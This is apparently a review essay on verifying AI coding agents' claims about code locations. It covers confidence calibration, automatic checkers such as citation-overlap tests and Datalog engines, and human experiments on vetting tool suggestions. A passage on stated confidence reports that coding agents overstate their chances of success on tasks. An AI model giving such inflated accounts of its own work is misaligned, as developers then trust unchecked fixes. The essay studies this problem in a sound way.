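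The judge also gave much lower scores when it had a checklist. GPT-5.2's answers got 91% without one and 76% with one. But the team checked only whether the judge agreed with itself, and a judge can give the same wrong score every time. The checklist may also be wrong if the accepted answer it came from was wrong. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), which builds a similar benchmark from Stack Overflow, acknowledges that accepted answers "are not guaranteed to be universally correct".

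### Whether stated confidence helps

A model can give a confidence level with each claim. If these levels were well calibrated, about 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence would be true. A developer deciding whether one of those claims is worth checking could then use 0.2 as p, the chance that the claim is false.

There is little evidence on whether agents' confidence in location claims matches their accuracy. Sapunov asked agents to give a confidence for every connection and defined a way to score it, but reported no results. There is more evidence about whole tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour (2026) asked coding agents for the probability that a fix would succeed. In one example, the estimate was 72% before any work began and 78% partway through. The agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, depending on the model, and all of them were overconfident.

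Agents might be better calibrated about where a bug is than about whether they fixed it. Kim and colleagues found that an agent can edit the right functions and still fail to fix the bug, so an agent that is overconfident about its fix isn't necessarily overconfident about the location.

Even badly calibrated confidence can help a developer decide what to check first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave inflated numbers, but higher numbers still tended to go with success.

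Well-calibrated confidence scores, however, can be useless for ranking claims. If 90% of a model's location claims are true and it gives every claim 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the false claims. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) encountered this problem with programs trained to predict agents' behaviour. The agents found the right files so often that a program giving the same probability every time would have been nearly calibrated.

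Developers can test how reliable a model's confidence is on their own code by checking some of its claims. Suppose a model calls 20 claims certain and 6 turn out to be false. The best estimate of the false share of such claims is 30%, although with so few claims the true share could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%.

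## Programs that check a model's claims automatically

A program can check thousands of claims with almost no effort, far more than the 20 or so a developer might check by hand. But passing a check may prove very little, depending on what the program tests. A pass could mean that the cited place exists, that the cited lines were in the model's context, that those lines support the claim, or that the claim follows from facts about the code.

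### Whether the cited place exists

A program can check a file path by looking it up in the repository's list of files. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 paths this way. The paths came from context files, which are instruction files such as AGENTS.md that coding agents load at the start of each session. People write many of these files, so the results are more useful for judging the checker than for judging models.

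The program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths. A manual review of 180 of these found that only 42% were real errors, so the true error rate was about 2.2%. The rest included examples, folders in the user's own project and files that only a build creates. The program was more reliable when it did find a path, since 99 of 100 such paths were correct.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lack of public data makes invented code harder to detect in private codebases. This is less of a problem when checking claims about where functionality lives, because the check needs only the repository.

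Function names are harder to check than paths because the program has to work out what each name refers to. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, studied invented library functions and parameters, a problem similar to fabricated locations. They ran Python code from six models through static tools, including the type checkers Mypy and Pyright, which work out what kind of value each variable holds and flag operations that value doesn't support.

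The static tools detected between 14% and 85% of the invented features, depending on the model and benchmark. But when the team examined 600 cases by hand, they found that the type checkers had often flagged the right program for the wrong reason:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
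| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Invented modules are the easiest to catch, since the tool only has to check what is installed. Invented attributes of an object are harder, because the tool must determine the object's type. For example, the type of a result can depend on how many columns of a table the program averages. Type checkers also rely on descriptions of each library, which can be incomplete. NumPy's random.choice needs a one-dimensional list, but its description omits this requirement, so type checkers accept a call that passes a list of pairs.

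The last column probably understates how well static tools could handle genuine inventions. Miranda-Pena and colleagues counted any program that failed with one of four kinds of error, and traced more than a third of the sampled failures in ODEX and BigCodeBench to ambiguous questions. The models are also old (GPT-4 and Claude 3 are among the strongest), so current ones may invent less. The tools' limits come largely from how Python works, and a better model wouldn't remove them.

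### Whether the model read the cited lines

A model can cite a real file that it never opened. Arafat (2025), in *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, built a system that accepts a citation only if it points to code that was in the model's prompt. It works like this:

1. The system splits a project's Python files into chunks, each a function, class or method, and records their line numbers.
2. When someone asks a question, it scores every chunk for shared keywords and for similarity of meaning, and combines the scores with weights of 0.45 and 0.55.
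3. It takes the four best files, follows their import statements to other files in the project, and adds 0.25 to the scores of chunks in those files.
4. It puts the best chunks into the prompt, up to about 12,000 characters, and tells the model to cite a file and line range.
5. It tests whether each cited range overlaps a chunk from the prompt. If the model gave no valid citation, the system adds the location of the top-ranked chunk.

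The import step helps when a relevant file shares few words with the question. For a question about where Werkzeug, a Python web library, checks HTTP methods before routing a request, the file exceptions.py ranked 18th, with a score of 0.43. The top-ranked file imports an exception from it, so the import bonus raised its score to 0.68 and its rank to third. Across the questions that needed several files, this step raised the share with complete evidence from 58% to 82%.

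A citation passes the overlap test if it shares at least one line with the code in the prompt. If the model cites lines a to b, and the prompt contained lines c to d of the same file, the ranges overlap when a ≤ d and c ≤ b. In one of Arafat's examples, a model cites lines 800 to 850 of a file that ends at line 664, and the test would reject this. But if the prompt had included the end of that file, a citation of lines 660 to 850 would pass, even though most of those lines don't exist. Requiring the whole cited range to lie inside a chunk (c ≤ a and b ≤ d) would also reject citations like this.

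Arafat tested six small open models on 180 questions about 30 Python projects and reports 92% citation accuracy with zero hallucinations. An answer counted as accurate if at least one of its citations passed the overlap test. In 32% of the accurate answers, the system had added the citation itself, so the models produced a valid citation of their own in only about 63% of all answers.

The zero applies only to answers that passed the test. The models' own hallucination rates in the same paper range from 2% for DeepSeek-Coder to 19% for Mistral. Arafat inspected a sample of the passing answers and confirmed that every cited location had been in the prompt. This suggests the software works as intended, but the overlap test checks the same thing, so the inspection adds no evidence about whether the answers were true. Arafat acknowledges that the method "cannot assess correctness", since a model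 may cite the right code and misread it.

The wrong Freemind answer shows how this could happen. A model that has read MindMapMapModel.save(File) can cite the method's exact lines and wrongly state that the method performs automatic saves. The lines exist and were in the prompt, so the claim passes.

Overlap checking also can't detect omissions, because it tests only the citations that are in the answer. Arafat nevertheless presents it as the remedy for an answer that cites Werkzeug's routing code but leaves out the file that defines the exceptions. The import graph is more likely to help, because it shows the model the missing file.

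In a smaller trial on Flask and Werkzeug, all 156 citations in 30 answers passed, and a manual review also found the explanations accurate. Arafat put the same 30 questions to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which answered from memory without the repository, and reports fabrication in 45% of its answers, although the count was 14 of 30, or 47%. The fabrications included both files that don't exist and line ranges that were off by 50 to 200 lines, though a wrong line range is much easier to recover from. But when Yang and colleagues tested newer agents that could explore the code, invented references were rarely the main fault in a poor answer.

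### Whether the lines support the claim

No general algorithm can decide whether the cited lines support a claim, because that depends on what the code means. A program can instead ask the model the same question again, showing it only the lines it cited, and check whether it gives the same answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tried this with text documents in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. The cited sentences failed to reproduce the answer in 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the model.

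The same test on code would catch citations that have little to do with the answer. It would be much worse at catching misreadings, because a model misled by the name save(File) would probably be misled again if it saw only that method.

A model can also look for evidence for and against a claim. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes a framework that attaches claims to points in a graph of the program. An agent then rates separately how strongly the evidence supports and refutes each claim. A developer could check the claims with weak support and strong refutation first, but these ratings are still a model's opinion.

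*VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that disguised the SWE-bench projects) divides the work differently. The system decides whether warnings from security scanners describe real bugs in C and C++ code. One warning was that a program might use part of a data structure before giving it a value. The model's output was that this was a false alarm because a helper function sets the value first.

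VulnSAGE leaves the model to judge whether the helper does enough. But the model's argument also depends on the program passing this particular structure to the helper, and on the helper passing the right part of it to the function that sets the value. The model has to list such assumptions with their files and lines, and a separate program checks each one against a graph extracted from the source code. If any assumption fails or can't be resolved, the argument doesn't count, although the model gets one chance to correct its citations. The model can't pass just by citing places that exist, because at least one assumption must be about a connection such as a call, an assignment or a flow of data.

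To measure the effect of this check, Chen and colleagues switched it off and ran the system again on two sets of warnings, using GPT-5.5:

| Outcome | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| libtiff: false alarms accepted as bugs, out of 43 | 4 | 14 |
| libtiff: real bugs recognised, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |
| SATE-V: real bugs dismissed, out of 23 | 1 | 3 |
| SATE-V: real bugs recognised, out of 23 | 21 | 20 |

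The check stopped ten false alarms in libtiff, an image library, but it also rejected one real bug. Four other false alarms passed because every connection the model cited was real, even though its conclusion was wrong.

This experiment covered only bug warnings, but location claims could be split in the same way. For example, "Automatic saving works by run() calling save(File)" combines a judgement about what automatic saving is with a factual claim about a call. A program can look up the call and find that it isn't there.

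### Whether the claim follows from facts about the code

Datalog is a language for writing down facts and rules, and a Datalog engine works out everything that follows from them. Here is a small program that finds the callers of saveInternal, using three of the calls in Freemind:

```
.decl calls(caller: symbol, callee: symbol)
calls("run", "saveInternal").
calls("save(File)", "saveInternal").
calls("actionPerformed", "save(File)").

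.decl answer(f: symbol)
answer(f) :- calls(f, "saveInternal").
.output answer
```

The lines that start with `calls` are facts. The rule below them has the symbol `:-`, which means "if", so f is an answer if f calls saveInternal. The engine compares the rule with each fact and returns run and save(File). Two more rules extend this to indirect calls:

```
.decl reaches(a: symbol, b: symbol)
reaches(a, b) :- calls(a, b).
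reaches(a, c) :- calls(a, b), reaches(b, c).
```

Asking what reaches saveInternal now gives actionPerformed as well, because it calls save(File), which calls saveInternal.

The engine's answers can be wrong if facts are missing or incorrect. A query for callers of run() returns nothing, because a timer starts it, so the false claim "run() is never used" would pass. It also matters who writes the facts, because if a model mistakenly added `calls("run", "save(File)")`, the engine would confirm the false claim that automatic saves go through save(File).

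*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) requires a correct explanation to state facts that are true of the code and draw a conclusion that follows from them. The method, which the team tested at Google, checks only the conclusion, and this is its main weakness. The model writes the facts itself, and the paper leaves comparing them with the code to future work, possibly using CodeQL, a tool for querying source code. The results therefore show only whether an argument is consistent with the model's own description of the code.

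One test used bugs in which a program reads memory before writing a value to it. An agent explored the code and explained the bug. Further model calls turned the explanation into a step-by-step trace, then into logical predicates, which are statements with a fixed form. For example, `flow("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375, "buffer", "stream_encoder.c", 2538)` (file paths shortened) means that the value of `data_` at line 375 of one file reaches `buffer` at line 2538 of another. A Datalog engine called Soufflé then looked for a complete chain from a variable without a value, through a flow to a second variable, to a place where the program uses the second variable.

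The agent, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, explained each of 20 bugs five times, and a person judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The engine confirmed only 18 of the 88, mostly because the model hadn't written down all the facts in its own explanation. Repeating that step five times and pooling the facts raised the total to 36, with at least one confirmed explanation for 13 of the bugs. The engine confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, so a "yes" was informative in this test, but a "don't know" meant very little because most valid explanations also went unconfirmed.

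Sistla and colleagues consider it safe to pool the facts because each repeat only adds missing ones and the formal check would catch inconsistencies. This seems optimistic. When a rule looks for a complete chain, extra facts can only make one easier to find, so a single invented flow could complete a false argument. Twelve invalid explanations are too few to show how often this would happen.

In the other test, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether two versions of a piece of code behave the same, and it was wrong about 8 of 20 pairs. The engine caught 6 of the 8 errors. It confirmed 9 of the 12 correct answers and rejected the other 3.

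One error the engine caught was the model's assumption, based on their names, that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were exact opposites. The engine treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the answer. Similar strictness caused its false alarms, such as rejecting a correct answer about a `switch` statement rewritten as a series of `if` statements. In the two errors the engine missed, the model hadn't fetched all the relevant code and wrongly concluded that the versions differed. The engine accepted these answers because it checked them against the same incomplete code.

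Most of this success may come from the engine's tendency to answer "not equivalent". In all six errors that it caught, the model had wrongly called two versions equivalent. A program that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors and missed the same two. It would have rejected six correct answers instead of three, so the engine's only improvement over this rule was to halve the false alarms.

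*Viverra* (2026) describes a method that checks the code itself instead of relying on a model's account of it. The method adds assertions about behaviour to a program that an AI model has written, then uses a model checker to explore every run in which no loop repeats more than a set number of times. LogicLoc, which Xu, Wu and colleagues built for structural questions, also works from the code. Neither can identify automatic saving unless someone first describes it exactly.

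### Claims that still have no automatic check

A program can check even some claims of absence if they are stated in exact terms. Ghimire and Damian collected 184 rules from context files, such as "the client code must never import server code". An agent could easily read such a rule as a fact about the program. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each rule in a precise form, the first author reviewed the results, and an ordinary program searched the code for imports that broke the rules.

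The program flagged 51 rules as broken on the day someone wrote them, and a manual review confirmed 33. In 15 of the 18 false alarms, the precise form didn't match the original sentence or left out an exception. The program also missed a violation in 5 of 40 sampled rules that had passed. With such a small sample, the true miss rate among passed rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. The missed violations were all ordinary import statements, since the study didn't count code that a program loads while it runs.

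Unlike these rules, "Freemind has no automatic saving" doesn't specify what code would have to be absent. Three of the six types of claim have this problem and still have no real automatic check: that a place in the code implements a feature, that it is the only place that does, and that the feature doesn't exist. A program can disprove a claim that something is never used, but can't always confirm it.

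| Claim | What a program can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This place exists | Whether an exact path or name is in the repository | Code that a build or the running program creates |
| It implements the feature | Whether the calls and data flows in the model's argument are real | Whether they amount to the feature |
| It is the only place | Nothing, unless someone defines what would count as another place | Whether there are others |
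| A calls B | Whether the code contains a direct call | Calls through dynamic dispatch or reflection |
| This code is never used | That it is used, if the program finds a use | Whether an empty result is complete |
| No such functionality exists | Nothing, unless someone defines what would count | Whether it exists under another name |

A program also checks only the facts that someone thinks to ask about. For example, a model might wrongly answer that automatic saving is in save(File). The method exists, the model may well have read it, and a query will confirm that it calls saveInternal, which writes the file. Checking whether run() reaches save(File) would expose the error, but run() doesn't appear in the answer.

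## Experiments on how people find code and vet automated suggestions

Automatic checkers leave the hardest claims for people to check, such as that a method implements automatic saving. Researchers studied how well people judge such claims long before chat assistants existed. Some watched developers navigate code with ordinary tools, which gives a baseline for judging AI models. Others gave people suggestions from a program, some of them wrong, and recorded how they responded.

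### How developers find code on their own

LaToza and Myers, in *Developers Ask Reachability Questions* (2010), report three studies of developers working on large programs. They define a reachability question as a search of the paths a program can take, looking for code that matches some description. An example is "What can trigger this screen update?"

In the first study, 13 developers spent an hour and a half on each of two changes to the text editor jEdit, which has about 55,000 lines of Java. To find hard tasks, LaToza and Myers searched jEdit for comments containing "HACK" and chose two design problems. The developers spent 68% of their time investigating the code, but half of their changes contained a bug.

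LaToza and Myers linked half of these faulty changes to reachability questions, though that was only eight changes, so the proportion is rough. In about three quarters of the eight, the developer had assumed something false without asking the question. Two bugs came from assuming that the program called a certain method only after calling another, when it also called the method in several other situations. Another developer removed a call that seemed to have no effect, and later code stopped working because the call had been clearing a flag.

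The code that would have corrected these beliefs was usually close. It was 1.75 calls away on average when a developer was wrong about what led to a method, and 3.5 when they were wrong about what the method went on to do. Checking would have taken fairly little effort, but the developers saw no reason to do it. In terms of the rule p × d × L > c, they treated p, the chance of being wrong, as close to zero.

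The three most experienced participants still inserted three of the eight bugs. Some of the others lost time because they didn't know their tools. One spent 16 minutes and another spent 10 on text searches and browsing to find a method they could have found in the debugger's call stack, which lists the methods running at that moment.

The second study surveyed 460 developers at Microsoft, who rated 12 questions related to reachability, including how the program implements a given feature. On average they reported asking more than nine such questions a day, and 82% rated at least one of the 12 as at least somewhat hard to answer. Developers with more experience, or more time in their current codebase, found the questions about as hard as others did.

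For the third study, LaToza and Myers watched 17 Microsoft developers doing their own work for about 90 minutes each. They picked out the five longest stretches of debugging and the five longest investigations of a possible change. Nine of these ten, lasting between 11 and 83 minutes, centred on a reachability question. One developer needed 66 minutes to find what was causing an error message. The developer had set up the project incorrectly, so an early text search for the message found nothing, wrongly suggesting that it wasn't in the code. The same search worked after the developer fixed the setup.

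Developers' guesses about why a program misbehaves are also mostly wrong. In *Asking and Answering Questions about the Causes of Software Behavior*, Ko observed several groups of developers debugging and found that they formed valid explanations in 10–20% of their attempts. If a button does nothing, for example, a developer might guess that the program never called its click-handling code, and use a breakpoint to check.

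An AI model could easily do better than this, although explaining a failure is a different task from locating a feature. Developers can recover from a low success rate if they test their guesses. But a model's answer may look like an established finding, and someone who reads it that way may not test it.

Ko's solution was the Whyline, a tool that lets a developer select part of a program's output and ask why something did or didn't happen. The tool works out the answer from the program's code and a record of what ran. In controlled experiments with three versions of the tool, people finished debugging tasks 20% to 800% faster and succeeded 20% to 200% more often.

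### Vetting a list of links

Some of the best evidence on vetting comes from requirements tracing. A requirement is a statement of what a program should do, and developers of safety-critical software often have to record which tests cover which requirements. A tracing tool can suggest links by comparing the wording, but a person has to approve them. The links in these experiments connected requirements to tests rather than code, so they aren't claims about where functionality lives. But the judgement is similar, because people had to decide whether an item matched a description and whether the list left anything out.

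Cuddeback (2010), in *Automated Requirements Traceability*, studied 33 people correcting lists of links between requirements and tests. Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, in *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, added enough participants to bring the total to 84, all of them students at two universities. The participants worked on a small Java code formatter with 32 requirements and 17 tests. The researchers judged 23 of the 544 possible links to be correct. Each participant received a list with precision and recall set by the researchers, and had about an hour to remove wrong links and add missing ones.

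The table shows the averages before and after. The starting figures come from subtracting the reported average change from the reported final average.

| Starting list | People | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% → 64% | 31% → 65% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% → 53% | 72% → 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% → 61% | 29% → 53% |
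| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% → 73% | 72% → 64% |

People greatly improved the worst lists but made the best ones slightly worse. Those who started with the best lists still finished with the highest precision, and their recall was about the same as that of people who started with the worst.

Most participants finished with precision and recall between 50% and 70%, an area Cuddeback calls a "hot spot". If people end up around 60% wherever they start, a list that starts at 30% will improve and one that starts at 75% will get worse. The starting list explained about 12% of the variation in final precision and almost none of the variation in final recall.

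Giving people a much more complete list did little to make their final answers more complete. The experiments can't show whether having a list helped, because everyone had one. None of the 84 people found exactly the right set of links, but each correct link was found by at least one of them. Two people who vet a list separately may therefore catch different mistakes.

Dekhtyar and colleagues then tested whether 11 other factors affected the results, including experience, confidence, time taken and whether people used software or paper. The only factor that mattered was how many suggested links people reported checking. The 14 people who reported checking nearly every link rejected many correct ones and finished with an average recall of 45%, compared with 65% for those who reported checking fewer.

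It is too early to conclude that careful checking does harm. The team tested 11 factors against six measures of accuracy, and about three of those 66 tests would look significant by chance alone. Four tests were significant, all of them for this factor, but the four measures involved overlap heavily. These participants may also have spent so much effort on the suggested links that they had little left for finding missing ones.

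The researchers suggest that the overall pattern may have arisen because participants seemed to have a good sense of how many links there should be, and so trimmed long lists and added to short ones. Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar's *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* describes activity logs from an earlier experiment, in which wrong decisions tended to go with taking unusually long over a link or reversing an earlier decision. There were too few logs to rule out chance. Hard links also probably take longer to judge, in which case hurrying people wouldn't help.

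Chitre and colleagues tested pop-up warnings about both habits. The nine people who finished with the warnings averaged 96% recall and took 82 minutes, compared with 78% and 75 minutes for the five who finished without them. The two groups started at the same size, but more people in the group without warnings failed to finish, so those who remained may not have been comparable.

Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues (2018), in *Vetting automatically generated trace links*, interviewed ten practitioners and ran an experiment with 33 participants. The text of the linked items helped people more than background information about those items. This suggests showing the code itself to the person judging a location claim.

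### When a list is worth reading

A list saves time only if checking its entries is quicker than searching without it. Dekhtyar, Hayes and Smith, in *Towards a Model of Analyst Effort for Traceability Research*, express this as a formula:

effort = R + α × (T − h) × (N − R) ÷ N

Here R is the number of suggestions, h is the number of those that are right, T is the number of right answers that exist, and N is the number of possible answers. Checking one suggestion takes 1 unit of effort, and finding one missing answer from scratch takes α units. The last part of the formula reduces the effort of searching as the person rules out more possibilities.

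In one invented example, there are 20,000 possible links and 500 correct ones. Tool A suggests 5,000 links, of which 200 are right, and tool B suggests 6,000, of which 300 are right. Tool B has better precision (5% against 4%) and better recall (60% against 40%). But the total effort is 5,000 + 225α with tool A and 6,000 + 140α with tool B, so tool B takes less effort only if α is more than about 12. For smaller values of α, reading the extra 1,000 suggestions takes longer than finding the 100 extra links by hand.

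The formula also implies that the next suggestion is worth checking only if it has more than about a 1/α chance of being right. For example, if finding a missing place in the code takes 20 times as long as checking a suggested one, it's worth reading further down the list as long as the next suggestion has more than about a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

This model assumes that people judge every suggestion correctly and continue until they have found everything, which none of the 84 participants managed. It also leaves out the damage from accepting a wrong suggestion. It therefore estimates the effort of reading a list better than the quality of the result.

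### Ranked lists of suspicious statements

The output of fault localization tools is closer to a location claim because it points to places in the code. A typical tool records which statements run in each test and ranks statements as more suspicious if they run mainly in failing tests. The idea resembles Software Reconnaissance, which compares runs that use a feature with runs that don't.

Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), tested one such tool, Tarantula, on graduate students. In the main experiment, 24 students had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One bug, in a 2,400-line Tetris game, made square blocks rise when they should have rotated. The other, in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines, caused a parsing error. Each student had Tarantula's ranked list for one bug and only the usual tools for the other.

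On Tetris, students took an average of 12.7 minutes with the list and 14.2 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Among the ten students who solved both bugs, the times were 8.9 and 14.5 minutes, a statistically significant difference. However, Parnin and Orso selected this group by its results, which weakens the finding. On NanoXML, the list made no significant difference.

The faulty NanoXML statement was 83rd on the list, which put it in the top 2% of the program's statements, but several students gave up on the list because it had too many false leads. To find out whether a better position would help, Parnin and Orso ran a second experiment with ten more students. For half of these students, the researchers moved the faulty statement from 83rd to 16th in NanoXML and from 7th to 35th in Tetris. Neither change had a significant effect.

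Many students didn't read the list in order but skipped around, looking for statements that fitted their own theories. Four of the students for whom the right Tetris statement had dropped to 35th found another statement from the same function in third place and worked from there. A list can thus be useful even if it ranks the right line low, as long as a statement near the top leads to the right function.

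The most important result for location claims is that most students kept using the tool after opening the faulty statement. Of the ten students for whom Parnin and Orso had usable records of this, only one stopped at that point, and the other nine went on for another ten minutes on average. Even a correct location may not look correct to someone who doesn't yet understand the problem.

In *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues objected that this evidence came from students working on two bugs in small programs. They recruited 36 professionals with three to four years of experience and used 16 real bugs from four Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Each person tried to fix four bugs, given a failing test for each but no description of the bug.

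One group had lists with the faulty statement in the first five places and fixed 98% of its bugs. Another had lists with it in sixth to tenth place and fixed 94%, and the third had no list and fixed 77%. The researchers made the lists themselves, filling the other places with random statements that had run during the tests.

Here are the times from this study and from Parnin and Orso's second experiment:

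| Study | Position of the faulty statement | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, 16 bugs | 1st to 5th | 11.4 |
| Xia and colleagues, 16 bugs | 6th to 10th | 16.4 |
| Xia and colleagues, 16 bugs | No list | 26.5 |
| Parnin and Orso, Tetris | 7th | 10.2 |
| Parnin and Orso, Tetris | 35th | 12.6 |
| Parnin and Orso, NanoXML | 16th | 18.5 |
| Parnin and Orso, NanoXML | 83rd | 15.2 |

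All the differences between Xia and colleagues' groups were statistically significant. The averages leave out bugs that people failed to fix, so they probably understate how much the lists helped.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Xia and colleagues point out that both 16th and 83rd place may be too far down for anyone to trust the list, and that comparing five students with five others could easily miss a real effect. In their own study, at least 18 of the 24 people with a list checked the first five statements in order, but only 8 went on to the sixth. A list seems to lose much of its value once the right answer falls below about fifth place.

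Nearly all of these professionals also tested the suggestions by setting breakpoints on the first few statements in the list, running the failing test and looking at the values of variables. In one bug, the code divided a whole number by 2 and lost the remainder. None of the three people without a list fixed it. One of them suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of the many calculations caused it. The three people with the more accurate list fixed the bug in 7 to 16 minutes. One of them put a breakpoint on the second statement in the list and saw that the result was a whole number when it shouldn't have been.

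However, every list Xia and colleagues tested included the fault, so people who kept checking would always find it within ten statements. The wrong entries were also random, which probably made them easier to dismiss than a real tool's mistakes. The experiment shows that a correct answer near the top saves a lot of time, but it didn't measure how much time people lose when the list has no correct answer.

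### Locations compared with explanations

Knowing where a bug is may not be enough to fix it. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) compared the effects of suggesting fault locations and suggesting explanations. Twenty participants from a graduate course each worked on three faulty web programs, one with two possible fault locations, one with two possible explanations and one with no help. Each pair of suggestions listed a wrong one first and the right one second.

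Participants first saw only the program's behaviour, then its code, and finally could run and edit it. They wrote down their hypotheses at each stage. Among participants without help, only 3 of the first 27 hypotheses were correct (11%), a low rate consistent with Ko's figures. By the end, 15 of 38 were correct (39%).

| Help given | Bugs fixed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Two locations | 13 |
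| Two explanations | 16 |

In Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, developers' success rate rose from 55% without help to 80% with explanations. They report that explanations made developers "six times more likely" to succeed, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 11/9 without help and 16/4 with explanations, which is about 3.3 times as high. Adjusting for experience, knowledge and the difficulty of each bug raised the ratio to 6.2. The adjusted result was statistically significant, but chance could easily produce a raw difference of five bugs in an experiment this small.

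The locations had no significant effect on success or on how many people found the right explanation. This is unsurprising, because the programs were only 36 to 45 lines long and anyone could read them in full. Being told where to look should help much more in a program the size of Freemind.

The explanations also contained more information than the locations. One explanation was that a function returns a collection, which the program has to go through item by item, and this practically gives away the fix. Each explanation came with instructions for testing it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the test.

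### Suggested patches that pass the tests

A suggested patch goes further than a location or an explanation because a developer can simply accept it. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024), 40 students each tried to fix four of nine real bugs in Java projects. The patches came from the projects' developers or from automatic repair tools that predate chat assistants. Some of the tools' patches were "deceptive", meaning they passed all the project's tests without properly fixing the bug. The researchers warned all the students that a patch might not help and that passing the tests didn't prove a bug was gone.

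| Suggested patch | Attempts | Correct fix | Passed the tests but wrong | Failed a test | No fix submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive | 40 | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 45 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from developers | 44 | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(Nine attempts count in both of the last two rows because the tool and the developers had produced the same patch.)

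Silent defects rose from 15% of attempts without a suggestion to 67.5% with a deceptive patch. The fall in correct fixes, from 15 to 8, was only weakly significant, so the clearest harm was that people who might otherwise have submitted nothing submitted a wrong fix. Participants rated the deceptive patches worse than the correct ones, but most still ended up with a wrong fix. More experienced programmers were no better at spotting the problem.

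Correct patches from a tool raised the share of correct fixes from 38% to 98%. Eladawy and colleagues describe the effect as a 14,000% increase in success, but that figure is another odds ratio.

Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often its patches are right. Suppose a share s of its patches are correct and the rest are deceptive. Using the rates in the table, the expected share of correct fixes is 0.98s + 0.20(1 − s), which is higher than the 37.5% that people achieved alone if s is above about 22%. The expected share of silent defects is 0.675(1 − s), which is below the original 15% only if s is above about 78%. A tool that is right half the time would produce more correct fixes but more than twice as many silent defects. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the experiment was small.

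Deceptive patches didn't slow people down much, if at all. Attempts took 23.5 minutes on average with a deceptive patch and 24.9 minutes with no patch, so a manager who measured only speed and test results would see no harm. The failing tests quickly led everyone to the relevant method, so the experiment mainly tested people's ability to judge a fix rather than to find the relevant code.

### What carries over to AI models

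These findings about people probably still apply. People can open the right code without recognising it, and they may act on false assumptions that would take a minute to check. They also tend to give up on a list after a few wrong suggestions. Better suggestions won't remove these limits, although they may make them matter less.

The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over, because most participants were students, the programs were often tiny, and the researchers chose how many of the suggestions were wrong. A current model that is right far more often could save more time. It could also make people less inclined to check, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether it would.

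AI models also make different mistakes from those in Xia and colleagues' lists, where the wrong entries were random statements that happened to run. When a model wrongly says that Freemind's automatic saving happens in save(File), it names a method that does save files. That mistake is more like the deceptive patches, which also looked reasonable and passed the obvious check.

Unlike most of these tools, a model can include reasons with its answers. Several of Parnin and Orso's participants wanted to know why a statement was on the list, which Tarantula couldn't show. Alaboudi and LaToza's results suggest that a correct explanation can help. But their participants always had a correct explanation next to the wrong one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone gets only a convincing wrong explanation.

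A model can also answer follow-up questions, as the Whyline did in a limited way, but the Whyline's answers came from a record of what the program had done. A model that hasn't run the program may just give a new argument for the same mistake, so asking "are you sure?" gives little independent evidence. It's more useful to ask what the developer should see if the claim is true, much as Alaboudi and LaToza's explanations came with a way to test them. For the claim about save(File), the answer should lead the developer to the breakpoint test.

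## Experiments on people checking AI assistants

Several recent experiments tested how well people judge an AI model's output. None of those described here asked people to check claims about where functionality is in a large codebase. In the closest ones, programmers judged a model's statements about short functions, looked for faults in code a model had written, or answered questions about where to make a change.

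### Judging a model's statements about code

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each person saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a particular claim about a function's result is false. The functions were correct, but about half of the assertions were incorrect.

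People recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion seemed to require the same thing, but it kept any duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong. Running it once on lists like these would have exposed the fault.

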